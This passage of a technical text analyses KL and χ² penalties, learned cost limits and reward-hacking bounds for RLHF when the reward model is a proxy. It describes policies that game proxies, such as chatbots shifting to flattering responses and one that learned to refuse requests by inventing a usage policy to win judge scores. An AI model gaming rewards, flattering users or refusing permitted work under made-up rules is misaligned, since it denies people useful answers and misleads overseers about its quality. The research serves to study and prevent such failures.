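When nobody can write down the cost function, an agent can try to infer it from what experts avoid. The inferred constraint may depend on the experts' environment. The braking robot from the earlier example needs 3 free squares to stop from a speed of 3. Experts who drive it safely never have fewer than 3 free squares at that speed, so an agent may infer "at speed 3, keep at least 3 squares free".

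On a wet floor, the same robot might lose 1 unit of speed only every second step. It would then move 2, 2, 1 and 1 squares before stopping, or 6 in all. The inferred rule lets it come within 3 squares of an edge at full speed, and from there it is certain to fall. If the robot had better brakes than the experts had, the rule would keep it too far back and reduce its return.

The learner has inferred the viability kernel for one set of dynamics, but the constraint that carries over to other dynamics is "do not fall off the edge". More demonstrations on a dry floor cannot fix this, however accurately they identify the rule. The theorem for He and colleagues' expert-based filter avoids the problem by assuming that the expert and the final controller act on the same system.

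Demonstrations also leave the reason for a choice unclear. Experts may stay out of a loading dock because it is dangerous or because nothing there earns reward, and both explanations fit the demonstrations equally well. If a new task puts a large reward in the dock, an agent that guessed wrong will either take an unacceptable risk or give up the reward unnecessarily.

### Learned costs in language-model training

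*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applies cost budgets to language models. Human annotators compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label responses as safe or unsafe. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons. Another learns a cost from the harmlessness comparisons, using the safety labels to set the boundary between harmless and harmful responses at zero. A primal-dual method then trains the language model to maximise reward subject to a limit on average cost.

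Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of responses cost −1 and 10% cost 5, the average cost is −0.4, which meets a limit of 0. This happens even with a perfect cost network, because the limit applies to the average.

An optimiser can also exploit errors in the cost network. Suppose 1,000 harmful answers to a question would all earn more reward than any harmless one, and the network flags 99% of them. An exact optimiser chooses one of the ten that the network misses. High accuracy on a test set therefore gives little protection if training can search for the exceptions. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training and collected new labels on the latest model's responses between rounds, which improves coverage of the kinds of responses the optimiser has moved towards.

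Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model against a pessimistic version of the cost limit. They then test it on held-out data and return it only if a confidence bound on its cost is within the limit. This test controls the error from using a finite sample of prompts. If a learned network supplies the costs, however, the test does not catch harmful responses that the network scores as harmless.

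A guarantee for an offline policy also stops applying when training resumes. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that train first on fixed data and then online, against an ensemble of three learned reward models. It reports that more conservative offline training, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, led to more exploitation of errors in the learned reward when the models reached responses unlike the reward models' training data. This contradicts the common assumption that conservative offline training makes the online stage safer. The pessimism theorems do not rule this out, because they limit the loss of the policy that offline training returns and do not cover later optimisation without the penalty.

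## Penalties for leaving a reference policy when the reward is a proxy

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises a chatbot's score on a reward network learned from human comparisons. The score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what people want, and it can be badly wrong for responses unlike those that people compared. Developers therefore usually penalise the chatbot for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. With x for the prompt, y for the response and r̂ for the proxy, the objective is:

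maximise E[r̂(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new policy's responses. If 1% of the reference's responses to a prompt are good, a policy that gives only those, in the same proportions, has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. If a whole response counts as one action, every task has one step, so V_r is the average reward per response.

As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains, this problem has a unique solution, which multiplies the reference's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

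π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### What the penalty costs when the reward is correct

Suppose first that r̂ equals the true reward r. The basic inequality for fixed penalties then applies, with the divergence in place of the cost. For any comparison policy π,

V_r(π) − V_r(π_β) ≤ β [KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)] ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

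The loss is therefore at most β times the comparison policy's divergence from the reference. This bound is zero when the comparison policy is the reference itself, so training on a correct reward never leaves the chatbot worse than it started. Entropy regularisation is the special case in which the reference policy is uniform.

If 1% of responses have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0.5, the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.46 and the actual loss is 0.20. At β = 0.05, the bound halves to 0.23, but the loss falls to 0.002.

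A small error in every reward does limited harm. If r̂ is within ε of r for every response, the score r − β KL of the trained policy is at most ε²/(2β) below the best possible. This follows because the shortfall equals β times the divergence between the policies that are optimal for r̂ and for r, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds that divergence by ε²/(2β²). Adding the cost of the penalty gives

V_r(π) − V_r(π_β) ≤ β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ε²/(2β)

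A larger β makes the policy less sensitive to errors but reduces return more. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a regret bound for agents that learn over many episodes. The model-error term in this bound also grows with the square of the error. The result assumes light-tailed noise and a limit on the error at every point.

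### A proxy that is wrong for a few responses

Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives three kinds of response:

| Response | Share under the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| good | 49% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| flattering | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The proxy is exact for 99% of responses, but the best policies for the KL objective depend heavily on β:

| β | Flattering share | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
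|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Weakening the penalty at first raises the true reward, because good responses replace poor ones. As the penalty weakens further, flattering responses replace the good ones, and the true reward falls below the reference policy's while the proxy reward keeps rising. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as a policy optimised for a proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy.

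*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows more generally that stronger optimisation makes an unwanted trait more common if the trait is over-represented among the reference policy's high-scoring responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives an example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive in training.

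### A bound based on correlation

The uniform error bound is useless in this example, because ε is 1 for flattering responses. Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward on average over what the reference policy does. Their theorem covers MDPs of any length and uses four quantities:

- G, the proxy gain, is (1−γ)[V_r̂(π) − V_r̂(π_ref)] divided by the standard deviation of r̂ under the reference. The factor 1−γ turns a discounted total into an average per step.
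- T, the true gain, is the same quantity for r.
- ω is the correlation between r̂ and r over the state-action pairs that the reference visits, weighted by its occupancy measure. It must be positive.
- χ² is the sum of (μ(s,a) − μ_ref(s,a))²/μ_ref(s,a) over all pairs, where μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of π and π_ref.

For any policy that stays within the state-action pairs the reference visits,

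T ≥ (1/ω) × [G − √((1−ω²) χ²)]

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and then looks at the difference D = r̂ − ωr. Under the reference, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + ω² − 2ω² = 1 − ω². Under π its mean is G − ωT, which equals the sum of (μ − μ_ref) × D over all pairs. Writing each term as (μ − μ_ref)/√μ_ref times √μ_ref × D and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

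G − ωT ≤ √(χ² × (1−ω²))

which rearranges to the theorem.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6√χ²)/0.8 standard deviations, where 0.6 = √(1 − 0.64). At χ² = 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At χ² = 4, it may fall by up to 0.25 standard deviations despite the same proxy gain. With γ = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the guaranteed gain is 1 unit of return and the possible loss is up to 0.5 units.

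In the chatbot example, the correlation is 0.95. At β = 0.2, the theorem guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.69, and the actual average is 0.73. At β = 0.05, the guarantee falls to 0.377 and the actual average to 0.378.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the result to

T ≥ ωG − √(1−ω²) × √(χ² − G²)

The rescaled true reward is ω times the proxy plus √(1−ω²) times a part uncorrelated with it. If a policy's shift in occupancy raises the proxy by G, it can change the uncorrelated part by at most √(χ² − G²). The guaranteed gain in rescaled true reward is therefore ωG − √(1−ω²)·√(χ² − G²). With ω = 0.8 and G = 1, this sharper bound raises the guarantee from 0.5 to 0.8 at χ² = 1, but only from −0.25 to −0.24 at χ² = 4. Both bounds turn negative when χ² exceeds G²/(1−ω²), or about 2.8 here, so the sharper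 bound doesn't make any more policies provably safe.

The theorem also limits the loss against the best policy. If the reference policy's return is within some distance of the optimal return, the trained policy's loss is at most that distance minus the guaranteed gain. However, for each correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which the guaranteed gain is zero for every policy, even though some policy improves both the true and proxy rewards. Maximising the bound then avoids reward hacking but does not guarantee any improvement.

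A designer also needs to know ω. If the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 20% of that variance gives a correlation of at least 0.8. Measuring the error requires accurate judgements of a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

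The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities in the states the new policy visits, while the theorem compares occupancy measures. Over a long horizon, a small change in action probabilities can cause a large change in occupancy. Suppose a robot on the warehouse floor enters the dock with probability 0.01 per step and then stays there. At γ = 0.99, it spends half its discounted time in the dock. If a new policy doubles the probability to 0.02, that share rises to 66%, but the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities on the floor is only 0.004. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the shift in occupancy is almost the same, but the divergence is a tenth as large.

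Laidlaw and colleagues use this effect to prove an impossibility result. In their MDP, the proxy rewards time in a state like the dock, and the true reward penalises it. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the correlation between the two rewards at any chosen ω. For every penalty that increases with a divergence between action probabilities, including KL and χ², they choose γ close enough to 1 that doubling the probability of entering the bad state raises the penalised proxy score but lowers the true reward below the reference policy's.

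The result shows that no penalty coefficient is safe in every MDP. A coefficient tuned to one MDP may still work there, because the result relies on choosing the MDP after the penalty.

The same thing happens in a simulator of insulin treatment. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference stays close to it in action probabilities, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

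This problem does not arise for ordinary chatbots. If a whole response counts as one action, there are no later states to drift into, so the two kinds of divergence are equal. If each word fragment counts as an action, the two KL divergences are equal up to a factor of 1−γ, because only one sequence of fragments leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the equivalence to fail for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, because other people and programs then influence the next state.

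### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in the insulin simulator and four other environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute. Without a penalty, a self-driving car stopped on a slip road for ever, so that traffic on the motorway could speed past.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
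- In a chatbot task, a reward network with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the truth.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.

The ORPO algorithm trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and uses its output to estimate the ratio of their occupancy measures. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

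| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ², state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
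| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Penalising occupancy rather than action probabilities made more difference than the choice between KL and χ². In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on action probabilities gave policies that at best performed about as well as the reference policy, whereas every occupancy penalty improved on it.

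KL did better than χ² in several comparisons. Applied to state occupancy, KL gave the best penalised result in the pandemic task and scored −1.34 in traffic, against −2.18 for χ². The traffic result is unreliable because KL's standard deviation over the five runs was 22.6, compared with 0.38 for χ². Applied to action probabilities, KL was also slightly ahead in the pandemic, glucose and grid-world tasks.

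On the chatbot task, χ² was less sensitive than KL to the coefficient. χ² beat the reference at every tested coefficient from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at KL's best coefficient, one of the five runs ended in reward hacking, with a win rate of 12% against the reference.

Staying near the reference can also rule out most of the possible improvement. The best penalty in the glucose task achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward, but the best in the pandemic task achieved only 21%.

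These results make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient using the true reward, which a designer normally can't observe. Liu, Sun and Zheng retested ORPO in the same environments and found that in some of them its policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. The theorem does not cover such policies. The second network had not been trained enough to detect these visits reliably, and training it longer greatly reduced them. Liu, Sun and Zheng's own method maximises the sharper bound, and its policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's.

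### Rewards with heavy tails

Rewards between 0 and 1 limit how much one bad response can raise the average, but many learned reward models have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that without such a limit, a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

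Suppose the reference's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions:

| Threshold t | Share above t | Rise in average proxy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

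The proxy gain stays near 15 because the extreme responses become rarer in the same proportion as their scores rise. The KL divergence is about the new share of these responses times the logarithm of the factor by which that share has grown, and it tends to zero because the logarithm rises more slowly than the share falls. Replacing 10 by a larger number can make the proxy gain as large as we like with a KL divergence still close to zero, so the penalised problem has no best policy, and the constant Z in the formula for π_β is infinite.

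If true quality has a light tail, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is near zero also has nearly the same average quality as the reference. The chatbot can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them.

Capping the divergence instead of penalising it may not help. Kwa and colleagues describe a chatbot that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses and how often and how extremely it exploits errors in the reward. More extreme exploits raise the proxy reward, and the chatbot can stay under the cap by making its ordinary responses worse, which lowers the proxy reward only slightly.

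The penalty works under stricter conditions. Kwa and colleagues show that average true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero if the proxy is true quality plus an independent error, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. For example, if quality and error are normally distributed with variances 1 and 4, their averages under π_β rise by 1/β and 4/β, so one fifth of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality.

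Independence is essential. Suppose the error has variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is still right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores now come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. As β falls, average quality levels off at 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit for a closely related form of selection, but there too, higher quality within the range makes a high score more likely, so the limit is 1.)

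To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed overall, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text also found no way to raise the reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best text it found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But earlier experiments had shown true quality falling as optimisation continued. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is errors that depend on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

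Limiting the proxy to a fixed range removes its heavy tail, but also removes information when the true reward is heavy-tailed. In share trading, for example, an agent with capped rewards would ignore very large gains and losses.

### Why a χ² penalty is stricter

In the last table, χ² grows as KL shrinks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example that standard deviation is 0.87, so a rise of 15 requires a χ² of at least 300. If the variance is infinite, the χ² bound gives no protection either.

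*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). The paper proves that bounding such a divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for heavy tails that shrink like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1. In its experiments, which included searches for text that fools the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

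A χ² penalty also helps when rewards are bounded but the data are limited. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) study chatbots trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. They measure coverage by C, the average of π/π_ref over the responses of π, which equals 1 + χ². If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the reference, its average error under π can be as large as 0.1 × √C. This bound is 0.2 at C = 4 and 1 at C = 100, so a smaller χ² gives a tighter limit on the reward's error under the new policy.

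With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty allows the ratio π/π_ref to reach e^(1/β), while the χ² penalty limits it to roughly 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 485 million and 21.

In the example with flattering responses, replacing β KL with (β/2)χ² at β = 0.05 lowers the share of flattering responses from 53% to 6% and raises the true reward from 0.38 to 0.75. With the χ² penalty, the policy earns a higher true reward than the reference policy at every β above about 0.005, whereas with the KL penalty β must be above about 0.06. If β is small enough, the policy mostly flatters under either penalty.

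Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward network. They prove that about C/ε² comparisons are enough to get within ε of the performance of any comparison policy with coverage C. This count omits logarithmic factors and a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. As with the uncertainty penalties in the previous section, only the comparison policy needs good coverage, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the network can represent. The best β for χPO depends on C, which the designer doesn't know, and choosing β without using C replaces √C with C in the loss bound.

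### Tests on newer language models

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on scores from other language models, called judges. They used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, both to label the judges' training data and as the ground truth. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first, the judge's scores kept rising while the stronger model's fell. The training used no KL penalty by default, because the researchers had not found that one improved performance.

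When the judges reasoned before scoring, the chatbot also received high marks from the stronger model, but it did so by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1 also wrongly favoured these responses on a public benchmark, where the chatbot won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reward model used in place of the truth, as in the five-environment experiments, can therefore have exploitable errors too.

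Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large training runs that improved reasoning without it, using rewards computed by fixed rules. If such a reward is accurate, the penalty mainly reduces return. For learned rewards, the paper describes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage without fixing the proxy, and recommends correcting the reward itself.

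*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies where small changes in the network's parameters barely affect the objective. The paper derives a link between this flatness and the accuracy of the reward model. The method did better than a KL penalty in RLHF, in mathematics with rule-based rewards and in mathematics with a language model as judge. In the RLHF comparison, however, a GPT model decided which responses were better, so that result depends on another proxy.
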